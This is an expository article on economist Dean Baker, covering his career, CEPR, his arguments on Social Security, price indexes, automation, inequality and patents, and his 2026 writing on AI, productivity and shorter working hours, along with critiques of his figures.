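# Dean Baker, economist and co-founder of the Center for Economic and Policy Research

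## Education, early career and the founding of CEPR

Dean Baker (born 1958) is an American macroeconomist. In 1999 he and Mark Weisbrot founded the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a progressive think tank in Washington that is unrelated to the European research network with the same initials. Baker is known largely for a 2002 paper that warned of a housing bubble years before it burst, and for arguing at length in his 2016 book *Rigged* that government policy has widened inequality more than technology has. He has criticised newspapers' economic reporting since 1996 and has recently written a good deal about artificial intelligence.

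Baker grew up in Chicago and studied at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, graduating in 1981 with a degree in history and minors in economics and philosophy. According to Paul Wachter's *Bubble Buster*, a 2010 profile in the college's magazine, Baker had not taken a single economics course by the middle of his third year. He then sat in on David Weiman's class on American economic history. Weiman remembered him as "hostile to economics" and constantly arguing, and suspected that this was because the department was full of conservatives. Greg Hannsgen and Keith Head, two economists who studied there soon afterwards, wrote to the magazine to disagree, saying that most of the professors they remembered were liberals or moderates.

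Baker earned a master's degree at the University of Denver in 1983 and a doctorate at the University of Michigan in 1988. His thesis, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2019), was "The Logic of Neo-Classical Consumption Theory". Neoclassical consumption theory is the textbook account of household spending, in which people have settled preferences and choose the combination they like best from everything they can afford now and later. Baker told Wachter that Michigan had several progressive economists, but that they were "outcasts in the department".

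Baker ran for Congress while a graduate student. Police had arrested him at two sit-ins against the local Republican congressman, Carl Pursell, who had voted for military aid to the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. In 1986 Baker won the Democratic primary in Michigan's second district, campaigning to end that aid, but lost to Pursell in November.

After a year as a lecturer at Michigan he became an assistant professor at Bucknell University in 1989. "I enjoyed teaching, but I really wanted to do policy work," he told Wachter. In 1992 he moved to the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a labour-oriented think tank in Washington, and he stayed until 1998, the last year or so as senior economist. (Wachter's profile has him there for more than a decade, which the dates in the CV rule out.)

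### Prices and pensions

Many of the papers the Economic Policy Institute lists for Baker from those years are about Social Security, the federal budget and inflation. Two disputes gave him a way of arguing that he has used ever since. He takes an official figure, works out what else would have to be true if it were right, and asks whether the people quoting it accept those implications.

The first dispute concerned the consumer price index, the government's measure of what a typical urban household pays for goods and services. Congress had tied Social Security pensions and income-tax brackets to the index, so an error in it affected a great deal of money. In December 1996 a commission appointed by the Senate Finance Committee and led by the Stanford economist Michael Boskin concluded that the index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year. It attributed 0.4 points to shoppers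 who switch to cheaper goods when prices change, 0.1 to shoppers who move to discount stores, and 0.6 to new and better products whose value the statisticians missed. If Congress had cut the yearly pension increase by 1.1 points, a retiree's cheque after twenty years would have been about a fifth smaller than under the existing rules.

Baker replied in *Getting Prices Right* (1997), a volume he edited. If the commission's estimate also held for earlier decades, the error of 1.1 points a year would compound to about 55 percent over forty years. Living standards would then have risen far more than the official statistics showed, and people in the past would have been far poorer than anyone had supposed. The typical family of 1955 would have lived close to the poverty line of the 1990s. If real wages were growing a full point faster than the statistics showed, future workers would also be much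 richer than forecast, and it would be hard to justify asking pensioners to give something up for their sake.

This tests whether a set of beliefs is consistent. It does not measure the error, and a defender of the commission could answer that the error had been smaller in earlier decades. The commission's measurement has held up rather well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its formulas in 1999 to allow for some switching between goods, yet Brent Moulton, who had worked on the index there, estimated in 2018 that an overstatement of about 0.85 points remained. Baker's side won on policy, since Congress never made the cut in pension increases.

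The second dispute was over Social Security's survival. The programme pays pensions mostly out of a tax on current wages and keeps past surpluses in a trust fund. In 1999 its trustees projected that the fund would run out in 2034, after which the tax would cover about 70% of promised benefits. Many politicians and commentators called this a crisis, and some wanted workers to put part of the tax into private accounts invested in the stock market.

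Baker and Weisbrot set out the opposing case that year in *Social Security: The Phony Crisis*, arguing mainly that the shortfall was small. The trustees put it at roughly 2 percent of taxable wages over 75 years and assumed that real wages would grow by about 0.9 percent a year, which would raise the average worker's pay by 37 percent after 35 years. Closing the whole gap with a higher tax would reduce that gain to about 34 percent, a real cost but hardly a case of one generation robbing another.

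They also thought the promised returns on private accounts were unrealistic. Advocates assumed that shares would keep earning 7 percent a year above inflation. But unless share prices rise relative to profits, the long-run return equals what companies pay out, as a percentage of the share price, plus the growth rate of profits. At the end of the 1990s dividends were typically under 1.5 percent of the share price, as Wachter notes, and the trustees expected the economy to grow only about 1.5 percent a year, which together give a return of about 3 percent. Companies also return money by buying back shares, but not enough to make up the other four percentage points. So either the economy would grow faster than the trustees expected, which would shrink Social Security's gap, or the accounts would earn less than promised. Baker returned to the question in 2005 in "Asset Returns and Economic Growth",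 written with Brad DeLong and Paul Krugman.

Shares returned more than 3 percent a year between 1999 and 2025, partly because profits took a growing share of national income, but they returned less than 7 percent. Baker and Weisbrot were right that Social Security was not about to collapse. The trustees' 2025 report projected that the combined funds would run out in 2034, the same year projected a quarter of a century earlier. However, the shortfall had grown to 3.8 percent of taxable wages, so waiting has made it more expensive to close.

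Both disputes depended on productivity growth, the yearly rise in output per hour of work. At 3 percent a year, roughly the American rate in the postwar boom of 1947 to 1973, output per hour doubles in about 24 years, compared with 47 years at 1.5 percent. Wages rose along with productivity during the boom, but productivity growth does not guarantee wage growth. Baker has often illustrated this with the $7.25 federal minimum wage, which he calculated would be about $24 an hour if it had kept pace with productivity since 1968. In March 2022 he published a correction lowering his figure to $21.50 after finding a spreadsheet error.

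Baker believes that whether workers share in the gains depends largely on full employment, meaning unemployment low enough that employers must compete for workers. Cleaners and warehouse workers can then ask for more pay. In the mid-1990s, many economists believed that unemployment much below 6 percent would make inflation accelerate, and that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, should raise interest rates before unemployment fell that far. Unemployment fell to 4 percent in 2000 without inflation accelerating. Baker credits Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, with defying the conventional view, though he often criticises him on other matters. Baker wrote two books on full employment with the economist Jared Bernstein, in 2003 and 2013.

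### CEPR

Baker and Weisbrot, who both had doctorates from Michigan, founded CEPR in 1999. CEPR says its purpose is to promote "democratic debate on the most important economic and social issues". It has done this by researching particular policies and by explaining its own and other people's research to readers who are not economists. CEPR lists Baker's fields as housing and macroeconomics, intellectual property, Social Security, Medicare and European labour markets. Other staff work on international questions, especially Latin America and the International Monetary Fund.

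CEPR's politics are left of centre. Its economists have backed the Affordable Care Act and a higher minimum wage, and have been sympathetic to left-wing governments in South America. That sympathy led to a public quarrel with the Organization of American States in 2019, when CEPR attacked the organization's audit casting doubt on Evo Morales's re-election in Bolivia. CEPR commissioned two researchers from an election laboratory at MIT, who found no statistical evidence of fraud, but the organization called their work unscientific. Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate, sits on CEPR's advisory board, according to its *About* page.

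Baker was co-director of CEPR from 1999 to 2018 and has been senior economist since, though many biographical notes still call him co-director. CEPR now describes him as "Senior Economist and CEPR co-founder". In the tax filings on ProPublica's *Center For Economic And Policy Research* page, Baker last appears as co-director in the filing for 2018, and from 2019 the co-directors are Weisbrot and the labour economist Eileen Appelbaum. CEPR's current staff list has about thirty people, including interns, plus some twenty research fellows.

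CEPR was small for most of its history. Between 2011 and 2017 it spent just under $2 million a year, while its income varied between $1.2 million and $2.6 million. Revenue then rose to $4.3 million in 2019 and $14.7 million in 2021, and was $13.9 million in 2022. Spending rose more slowly, to $4.9 million, so by the end of 2022 CEPR had net assets of $25.4 million. It has since begun to draw on those assets, taking in $3.3 million and spending $6.1 million in 2024.

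Nearly all of this income comes from donations, which made up 95 percent of it in 2022. The Hewlett Foundation's *Center for Economic and Policy Research* page records a $100,000 grant in 2021 for general running costs, and the Bauman Foundation gave $15,000 a year for much of the 2010s. Grantable's *Center for Economic and Policy Research* entry, compiled from tax records, lists 24 grantmakers that gave a total of $5.8 million between 2020 and 2025. The largest is a donor-advised fund, which lets individuals give without being named. But CEPR received more than $27 million in contributions in 2021 and 2022, so most of that money came from donors who are not on Grantable's list.

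### Watching the newspapers

Baker's press criticism began before CEPR was founded, as a weekly bulletin called "Reading Between the Lines" that started at EPI in April 1996. In January 1999 it became the *Economic Reporting Review*, first on the site of the media-criticism group FAIR and from August 2000 at TomPaine.com, a liberal opinion site. Each week Baker reviewed the economic coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and he praised good stories as well as criticizing bad ones. *Economic Reporting Review, 1/14/02* (Baker 2002) opened with the week's outstanding stories, including a *Times* report by Louis Uchitelle on how the recession was reaching more and more people.

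In a talk to the Washington staff of Cox News Service, *Reflections on Economic Reporting*, Baker (2003) looked back on seven years of the bulletin and described eight mistakes that journalists commonly make. The last issue came out in April 2006, and the blog *Beat the Press* replaced it the same month, first on the site of the *American Prospect*, a liberal magazine, and later at CEPR.

In a post at The American Prospect, Baker set out what he wanted from reporters as a list of new year's resolutions for 2007 from an association of economic reporters, which he admitted did not exist. The first resolution was to put numbers in context, because almost nobody can attach a meaning to a $40 million appropriation, a $196 billion transport budget over six years or a $70 trillion shortfall over the infinite future. He recommended giving budget items as a share of total spending or as an amount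 per person, and deficits as a share of GDP over the same period.

In 2007, there were about 300 million Americans, and the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion. The $40 million item comes to 13 cents per person. The transport budget is about $33 billion a year, which is 1.2 percent of federal spending, or roughly $110 per person. The right comparison for the $70 trillion shortfall is all future GDP, discounted to its value today. If GDP starts at $14 trillion and the discount rate is one percentage point above the growth rate, future GDP is worth 14 ÷ 0.01, or $1,400 trillion, and the shortfall is 5 percent of it. If the discount rate is two points above the growth rate, the shortfall is 10 percent.

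So a number can still be frightening in context. Five percent of GDP forever is several times the federal deficit of 2007, and the answer doubles with a modest change in one assumption. Baker uses the method both to calm people down and to show that a sum is large. In 2026 he applied it to Donald Trump's proposed increase in military spending, in a post that CEPR lists under the title "A $600 Billion Increase for the Military is a Ton of Money". The increase is close to 2 percent of GDP, or about $1,750 for each of some 340 million people.

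The same commentary now also goes out in a free Substack newsletter. Reletter, a newsletter directory, counted 527 issues in about two years in its *Dean Baker* entry, or about five a week. The tone is blunter than an academic journal's. In *The Trump Economy*, an October post, Baker (2026) accuses Republicans of "utter nonsense" about the economy Trump inherited, then goes through unemployment, wages and inflation figure by figure. He also hosts *Mostly Economics*, a weekly CEPR show.

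Baker has also written for general readers in other outlets. While he was still co-director, Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, listed his weekly columns for the *Guardian*, the *Huffington Post* and Truthout, and his articles in the *Atlantic*, the *Washington Post* and the *Financial Times*. In 2012 he and Kevin Hassett, a conservative economist, wrote in the *New York Times* about the damage that long-term unemployment does. More recent columns have appeared at Common Dreams, a progressive news site. In one from September 2026, reposted on Resilience, he argues that AI executives who knowingly endanger other people for profit should face very severe consequences if things go wrong.

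## Robots, inequality and the book Rigged

Baker began writing about automation in response to news coverage. After the 2008 financial crisis, reporters wanted to know why employers were hiring so slowly, and some blamed technology. This explanation looked fairly strong when Baker addressed it in a post for the American Prospect early in 2010, because output per hour had grown 5.8 percent in a year. He answered that productivity usually jumps as a recession ends. It had grown 6.9 percent in the year to early 2002 and 5.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 1983. He argued that jobs were scarce this time because the economy as a whole was recovering more weakly. EPI's *Don't blame the robots* cited him soon afterwards in answering a similar article in the *Wall Street Journal*.

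By January 2013 Baker was writing about robots by name in *Rising Inequality* (2013), a column for the PBS website. Productivity growth had slumped by then, which gave him a simpler argument. He wrote in *If Workers are Struggling to Keep Pace With Robots* (2014) that if robots were rapidly displacing workers, it was not showing up in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' data.

Baker made the argument to a wide audience in May 2015 in a *Los Angeles Times* op-ed, *The job-killing-robot myth*. A robot that replaces a worker lets a firm make the same amount with fewer hours of work, so if robots were replacing people across the economy, productivity should have been rising fast. Baker put productivity growth over the previous decade at 1.4 percent a year. In later pieces, as the data and his starting dates changed, he put it at between 1.0 and 1.3 percent for the years since about 2005. Growth from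 1995 to 2005 had nearly matched the 3 percent of the postwar boom, and for much of both periods unemployment was low and wages were rising.

Over ten years, output per hour rises by 14 percent if it grows 1.3 percent a year and by 34 percent if it grows 3 percent a year. The country could then produce what it does now with about 12 percent fewer hours at the slow rate, or about 26 percent fewer at the fast rate. In an economy with 150 million jobs, that is 18 million or 38 million jobs' worth of work. Output per hour grew at the fast rate in the 1950s and 1960s, and most Americans stayed in work because total output grew as well.

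Output can keep up because people who pay less for one thing have money left to buy another. Baker's usual example is farming, which now employs less than 2 percent of American workers. If spending still falls short, the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates or the government can run a larger deficit. Neither is likely to cause much inflation when the economy's capacity is growing quickly.

*The Robots Taking the Jobs Industry* (2019), his fullest version of the argument, adds a consistency test like the one he had used on the consumer price index. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for Congress, expected productivity to grow 1.8 percent a year over the next decade. The Fed had been raising interest rates because it worried that employers were creating jobs too quickly. Anyone who believed that robots were taking the jobs had to think both institutions were badly wrong.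 Baker conceded that they might be, since the forecasters had missed both the 1995 upturn in productivity growth and the slowdown that began in 2006.

The historical link between productivity and wages is looser than Baker suggests in his shorter pieces. Productivity kept growing quickly after the 2001 recession, but the labour market was slow to recover. In *The Data Defying Job-Killing Robot Myth* (2017), he describes only "at least the first half" of the 1995 to 2005 upturn as a good time for workers. So fast productivity growth can accompany full employment and rising pay, but does not ensure them.

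### Bill Gates and Andrew Yang

In February 2017 Bill Gates proposed a tax on robots. He reasoned that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays tax on that income, so a robot doing the same job should be taxed similarly (Morris, 2017, *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*). The money would help retrain the people the robots replaced.

Baker replied in *Bill Gates Is Clueless on the Economy* (2017) that this amounted to a tax on productivity growth, which had averaged less than 0.6 percent a year over the previous six years. He argued that many of the economic problems that worried Washington, such as too few workers to support a growing number of pensioners, were really problems of slow productivity growth. Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, also opposed the tax, but in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical* he called it a major paradox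 that machines seemed to be destroying jobs at record speed while productivity barely grew. Baker saw no paradox because he did not believe that machines were destroying jobs at record speed.

Andrew Yang, a technology entrepreneur, based his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on the belief that automation would soon cause mass unemployment. Baker answered him on *Beat the Press* with the productivity figures. Bernstein and Baker (2019) replied at greater length in the *Washington Post* after a debate in which Yang warned that self-driving trucks would displace 3.5 million drivers and threaten another 7 million people who work in truck stops, motels and diners. Elizabeth Warren had blamed trade for lost jobs, and an Associated Press fact-checker had faulted her for it.

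Bernstein and Baker sided with Warren. Factory employment had stayed near 17 million from 1970 to 2000, despite continuing automation. Then imports from low-wage countries surged, and between 2000 and 2007 the United States lost 3.4 million factory jobs, a fifth of the total. Bernstein and Baker relied on Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, who found no burst of new technology large enough to explain such a rapid fall. Houseman has also shown that most of the apparently strong growth in factory output in those years came from computers, where statisticians count a faster chip as more output.

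### Who wrote the rules

If technology did not widen inequality, something else must explain why the top 1 percent's share of pre-tax income rose from about 10 percent in the late 1970s to about 20 percent in the early 2010s. Baker had been working on an explanation since *The Conservative Nanny State* (2006), where he argued that conservatives who praise free markets depend on the government to protect high incomes. In *The End of Loser Liberalism* (2011), he told progressives to worry less about taxing the winners to compensate the losers and more about the rules that determine who wins. In *Getting Back to Full Employment* (2013), he and Bernstein added the role of unemployment.

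*Rigged* (2016) brings these arguments together. Its premise is that no market exists without rules about property, contracts and money, and that governments choose those rules. American trade agreements, for instance, made it easy for companies to build factories abroad and ship the goods home, which put autoworkers in competition with people earning a fraction of their pay. Millions of people in poor countries would gladly train to American standards and work as doctors in the United States for less than American doctors earn, but licensing rules keep most of them out. Baker attributes this difference in protection to doctors' political power.

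The book estimates what the country would gain each year by changing the rules in five areas:

| Change | Low estimate ($ billion, 2016) | High estimate ($ billion, 2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Full employment | 1,115 | 2,300 |
| Less waste in finance | 460 | 636 |
| No patent and copyright monopolies | 217 | 434 |
| Corporate governance that restrains chief executives' pay | 90 | 145 |
| No protection for highly paid professions | 100 | 200 |
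| Total | 1,982 | 3,715 |

The total is roughly a tenth to a fifth of GDP. The largest saving listed under finance, $160 billion to $200 billion, would come from replacing private health insurers with a centralised system, and a tax on financial transactions accounts for nearly as much.

More than half of the total comes from full employment, which is also the least reliable part. The high figure is the gap between actual output in 2015 and the Congressional Budget Office's 2008 forecast, made before the depth of the recession was clear. Baker admits that this figure assumes the crash never happened or the government repaired the damage quickly, and he calls even the low figure, which assumes that half of the gap could be recovered, optimistic. He was right to be cautious, because output was still well below the old forecast when unemployment fell to 3.5 percent in late 2019, so much of the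 gap probably could not have been recovered.

Without that row, the total is still $0.9 trillion to $1.4 trillion. But the table measures what the economy might gain, and some of the gains would go to the rich, as Baker also says. We can't tell from it how much of the rise in inequality since 1980 these policies caused.

### Patents on robots

Baker's argument about patents matters most for robots, because it is his answer to people who accept his productivity figures but still expect the owners of the machines to take all the gains. Suppose a robot costs $5,000 to build and saves a warehouse $40,000 a year in wages. If any manufacturer may copy the design, competition pushes the price down towards $5,000. Every warehouse buys one, and competition between warehouses passes most of the saving on to customers as lower prices. If one company holds the patent, it can charge nearly as much as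 the robot saves, and the gain goes to its shareholders.

*Rigged* gives the American list price of Sovaldi, a patented hepatitis C drug, as $84,000 for a three-month course, when good generic copies cost $300 to $500 in India. Congress has also lengthened patent and copyright monopolies. In 1995 it changed the patent term from 17 years after approval to 20 years after application, and by 1998 it had extended copyrights to as much as 95 years.

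Baker doubts that weaker patents would slow innovation, provided the government paid for more research directly. He adds that people who fear runaway automation can hardly complain if it slows down a little. In the cross-country tests he cites, stronger patent protection seldom goes with faster growth, though he calls these tests far from conclusive.

Baker cites a survey of research laboratories in his case against patents, but the survey also poses a problem for his own account. The laboratories rated patents as less important to their profits than secrecy, a head start over competitors, and control of manufacturing and marketing. If the same is true of robot makers, they would keep a good part of their profits even if Congress abolished their patents. Baker's point holds best for products like drugs and software, which are expensive to develop and very cheap to copy.

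### Is productivity the right measure?

The blog EconoSpeak attacked the reply to Gates within days. Its post *Dean Baker is Clueless On Productivity Growth* (2017) relied on Harry Magdoff, who had pioneered productivity measurement in the 1930s and later called the economy-wide figure a "statistical flimflam". Nobody can say how much a nurse, a firefighter or a receptionist produces in an hour, so a national average that includes them means little. The post added that politicians and business leaders in the late 1970s had used weak productivity figures to justify holding down wages and cutting public spending.

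Baker had addressed the measurement problem a few months earlier in *Lack of Demand Is the Economy's Problem, Not Automation* (2016), where he wrote that the figures are imperfect but not off by two or three percentage points. A stronger reply is that a constant error cannot produce a slowdown. Statisticians would have to have become much worse at measuring output around 2005, and in many countries at once, since productivity growth slowed across the rich world. The complaint about the 1970s is historically fair, but Baker opposed the same policies.

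A more damaging problem is that displaced workers may end up in less productive jobs. Suppose a machine takes over a job that produces $60 an hour and the worker finds another that produces $20. The economy gains $20 an hour, instead of the $60 it would have gained if the new job were as productive as the old one. If many people move down in this way, automation can harm them badly while national productivity grows slowly. Baker partly accepts this, since he has said he hoped a tighter labour market would speed up productivity growth.

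### David Autor and the jobs in the middle

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, has popularised a similar account. Computers are good at routine work that follows explicit rules, such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly, and many such jobs used to pay middling wages. They are worse at managing people and cleaning rooms. The number of jobs therefore grows at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrinks in the middle, which economists call job polarisation. Autor and Dorn (2013) made this argument in the *New York Times* in *How Technology Wrecks the Middle Class*.

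Baker objected that the pattern stopped around 2000. In the 1990s jobs grew at both ends of the pay scale, but afterwards they grew only at the bottom, while the gap between high and middling wages kept widening. EPI's *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, a 2017 report by Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens, who thank Baker for his advice, makes the same case using Autor's chart. It adds that most wage inequality is between people in the same occupation. Between 1999 and 2016, pay rose by about 2 percent near the bottom, about 4 percent in the middle, 17 percent for the top tenth and 23 percent for the top twentieth. Mishel and Bivens argue that pay at the bottom should have grown fastest if employers had been competing for low-paid workers.

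That refutes the idea that rising demand for skilled workers explains what happened in the 2000s. It is weaker evidence against the idea that middle-wage jobs were disappearing. When people lose such jobs and crowd into shops and restaurants, low-paid employment grows and low pay stagnates, which is what happened. Machines, imports or a weak economy could have pushed them there, and the pattern of jobs alone does not show which did.

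Some of the best evidence for Baker's emphasis on full employment has since come from Autor. After the pandemic, employers struggled to hire, and wages at the bottom rose quickly. Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew estimated in 2023 that this had undone roughly a third of the increase in the gap between high and low wages since 1980. The gap narrowed in those three years even though technology had not regressed.

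### Counting the jobs robots took

Daron Acemoglu of MIT had told Baker in a *Boston Review* forum that technology was a "more potent source of change" than globalisation. In 2017 he and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University published a study, *Robots and Jobs*, that tried to measure the damage from industrial robots directly. They divided the United States into commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, and compared zones that had many jobs in industries installing robots, such as car making, with zones that had few. Between 1990 and 2007, employment and wages did worse where robots were more common, after allowing for Chinese imports and other influences.

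Comparing zones does not by itself give a national total, because cheaper cars may benefit everyone in the country. Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for this with a model of trade between zones, and estimated that robots had reduced employment by 360,000 to 670,000 jobs. The higher figure works out to about 40,000 jobs a year.

Mishel and Bivens accepted the local results as high-quality work but distrusted the national ones. The model assumes that the economy was at full employment in both 1990 and 2007, and it may miss jobs created far from the robots, including jobs building them. They conceded that dropping the full-employment assumption could make the estimated loss larger or smaller. Their more telling point was that, by Acemoglu and Restrepo's own estimates, Chinese imports reduced employment about three times as much as robots did. Other investment in information technology had no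 effect on jobs or a positive one.

Baker, then, had the scale about right for industrial robots before 2007. But robots are a small part of automation, and in 2022 Acemoglu and Restrepo published a broader study that included software. They attributed 50 to 70 percent of the change in wage differences between groups of American workers since 1980 to automation of the tasks those groups used to do. They explained that this could happen without a productivity boom because a machine only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces saves the firm very little, even though the worker loses the job.

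This is a serious challenge to the claim that policy rather than technology explains inequality, and slow productivity growth does not answer it. But the study does not explain the gains of the top 1 percent, because it compares groups defined by traits such as education, age and sex, and the top 1 percent pulled away from people of the same age with the same degrees. Baker's explanations, including finance, executive pay and patents, are much likelier there. Acemoglu also agreed in the forum that policy shapes who gains from technology, and wanted governments to encourage inventions that make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

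### Losses too small for the average

An entire trade, such as Yang's truck drivers, could disappear without pushing national productivity growth outside the range of figures that Baker quoted between 2015 and 2019. About 157 million Americans had jobs in 2019, and the 3.5 million drivers were roughly 2.2 percent of them. If self-driving trucks replaced every driver over ten years and nothing else changed, the country would produce the same output with 2.2 percent fewer hours. That would add a little over 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, raising a rate of 1.3 percent to 1.5 percent.

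The productivity argument is therefore evidence against a forecast that robots are taking jobs everywhere, but it is almost no use for judging their effect on one occupation or one town. The loss of 40,000 jobs a year that Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate would not show up in the productivity figures, though it fell heavily on particular places. Bernstein and Baker saw the same pattern in trade, writing of "people and places that have been left behind" when national unemployment was the lowest in fifty years.

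Another MIT economist argued in *Michael J. Piore responds to Dean Baker* (2017) that the problem is who bears the cost of adjusting, and that technology is harder to deal with than trade. In his reply to Gates, Baker proposed severance pay of two weeks for each year worked, to help the people who lose out and give firms a reason to retrain long-serving staff. Someone laid off after twenty years would get forty weeks' pay. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-serving Pennsylvania workers through the mass layoffs of the 1980s and found them still earning about 25 percent less several years later. At that rate, forty weeks' pay would cover the first three years of the loss.

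## AI, jobs and shorter working hours

Baker turned to modern AI about five months after ChatGPT's release. At the start of May 2023, the *New York Times* profiled Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google and worried that chatbots could replace paralegals, personal assistants and translators. In *Google AI Expert Warns of Massive Uptick in Productivity Growth*, Baker replied that Hinton was in effect forecasting soaring productivity. If the forecast came true, costs would fall, inflation would be less of a risk, and a smaller workforce could easily support more pensioners.

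*AI, Job Loss, and Productivity Growth*, a longer article Baker published on 12 June 2023, reuses most of the material from the robot columns, including the decline of farm work and the postwar boom. It also discusses a 2013 estimate by Oxford researchers that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk of automation, perhaps within two decades. If the country produced the same output with 53 percent of the hours after twenty years, output per hour would have risen by 89 percent, or about 3.2 percent a year. Baker says this is roughly the rate of the postwar boom.

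The article's one new idea is that AI could compete with doctors and lawyers, whom Baker had long described as sheltered from competition. Robots had mostly threatened factory workers and drivers. A medical technician, paid perhaps a third as much as a doctor, could enter a patient's test results into an AI system and get a diagnosis. AI might therefore narrow inequality, unless doctors used licensing rules to prevent this. Baker had doubts about an AI boom even though he expected developers to fix most of the factual errors that chatbots were then making.

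### Two claims

In September and October 2026, Baker wrote several pieces responding to Bill Gates's warnings that AI would take people's jobs. He made two independent claims, that AI is unlikely to cause a very large productivity boom and that such a boom need not cause mass unemployment.

Baker bases the first claim on other people's forecasts. In *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, a 3 September post, he cites the Congressional Budget Office's projections and says productivity growth of 3 percent a year over the next decade would be "very impressive". Elsewhere he cites studies of particular industries, which he reads as predicting gains no larger than those of the 1995 to 2005 technology boom.

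Baker again bases the second claim on the postwar boom. He adds that many European countries had even faster productivity growth in those years and shared the gains widely. He credits institutions that the United States has since weakened, and he wants to restore them.

Baker puts unions first. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to one in the 1950s and 1960s, and about 6 percent do now. In *On the Money*, his column for the newsletter Money Trail, he blames the law for the decline, above all the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. In most states, workers can refuse to pay the union that represents them. Companies that illegally fire organisers face trivial penalties, and many stall so long that a new union never gets a first contract. Baker would send such disputes to arbitration, as Canada does.

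Taft-Hartley cannot be the whole explanation, because American unions were strongest in the decades after Congress passed it. The comparison with Canada is better evidence. Union membership has fallen in Canada's private sector too, but about 15 percent of workers there still belong to a union, more than twice the American share.

Baker would also raise the minimum wage to match productivity growth since 1968, which he now calculates would bring it close to $28 an hour. That is more than the median wage, so over half of American workers would get a raise. Baker notes that unemployment was below 4 percent in 1968. But the minimum wage then was only about half the median, so the low unemployment that year is little evidence of what would happen if Congress set the minimum above the median.

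### The working-hours calculation

Baker's most frequent remedy is a shorter working year. In May, Baker (2026) wrote of productivity growth, "We have long known how to deal with it; we shorten work hours." In the autumn columns, he points out that 150 million jobs at 40 hours a week involve as much work as 300 million jobs at 20 hours. Congress made the 40-hour week standard with the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 (Baker dates it to 1937) and has not shortened it since.

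In *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, a post of 2 October 2026, Baker works through an example. Americans work an average of about 1,800 hours a year, compared with 1,690 in Canada, 1,500 in France and 1,330 in Germany. At the American average, 150 million workers put in 270 billion hours a year. Baker then supposes that AI raises productivity by a third over ten years. He says the country could produce the same output in 180 billion hours, which would allow everyone a 1,200-hour year, or a 30-hour week with twelve weeks of paid holiday.

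Baker's arithmetic is wrong. He cut the hours by a third, but if each hour produces a third more, the same output needs three quarters of the hours, which is 202.5 billion, or 1,350 per worker. Productivity would have to rise by half to bring that down to 1,200.

| Rise in output per hour over ten years | Yearly growth | Hours needed for the same output | Hours per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 270 billion | 1,800 |
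| One third | 2.9% | 202.5 billion | 1,350 |
| One half | 4.1% | 180 billion | 1,200 |
| Doubling | 7.2% | 135 billion | 900 |

The correction only slightly weakens Baker's argument. A 1,350-hour work year is slightly longer than Germany's but would still allow a 30-hour week with seven weeks off. The table also shows that a rise of a third, which Baker calls miraculous, would only match the pace of the postwar boom.

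The calculation leaves out pay. A reader commenting on the post asked whether employers would lower salaries if people worked 30 hours instead of 40. At an unchanged hourly wage, a worker who goes from 1,800 hours a year to 1,350 loses a quarter of their income. Hourly pay has to rise by a third, as much as productivity, to keep that income level. So workers can cut their hours without losing income only if something, such as a union or a tight labour market, makes employers pass on the whole productivity gain.

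Sharing out hours also assumes that people can do each other's jobs. If AI replaces paralegals, shortening nurses' weeks creates vacancies that the paralegals cannot fill without years of training.

### Too few jobs or too few workers

Baker has long complained that commentators worry about a shortage of jobs and a shortage of workers without noticing that these are opposite problems. His example in *It's Running Out of Workers Day at the Washington Post!* (2026) is a column by Nicholas Eberstadt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, on how the United States could cope with a shrinking population. Baker argues that if Eberstadt is right to worry, people who think AI will take all the jobs must be wrong, and that the *Post* should at least have asked Eberstadt to explain why. In the October post, he makes a similar complaint about Elon Musk, who predicts unimagined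 wealth from AI while warning that government debt will bankrupt the country.

The complaint is fair against anyone who holds both views about the same period, but a country can have too few care workers and too many junior programmers at once. A productivity boom also doesn't automatically pay for pensions. Social Security depends mostly on a tax on wages, so if AI raises profits while wages stagnate, the economy could grow quickly without closing the programme's shortfall, and Congress would have to tax something else to close it.

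### The evidence up to late 2026

Baker's first claim fits events up to mid-2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review for the Federal Reserve, staff members Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effects on employment had been small and somewhat mixed. They completed most of the analysis in June. American productivity growth had picked up in recent years, but probably for reasons that predated the spread of generative AI. Use of the technology was growing fast, though most firms still used it lightly or not at all.

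They disagree with Baker about the future, however. They think it is likely that AI will have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the change in the labour market is still to come.

The clearest sign of harm so far is among young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated a Stanford study that uses records from ADP, a large payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could affect and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the first group was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the second (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the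 gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Employers seem to have reduced young people's employment more by hiring fewer of them than by laying them off. The declines came mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and the pattern remains when technology firms are excluded. But the gap shrinks after accounting for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the ADP records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the declines.

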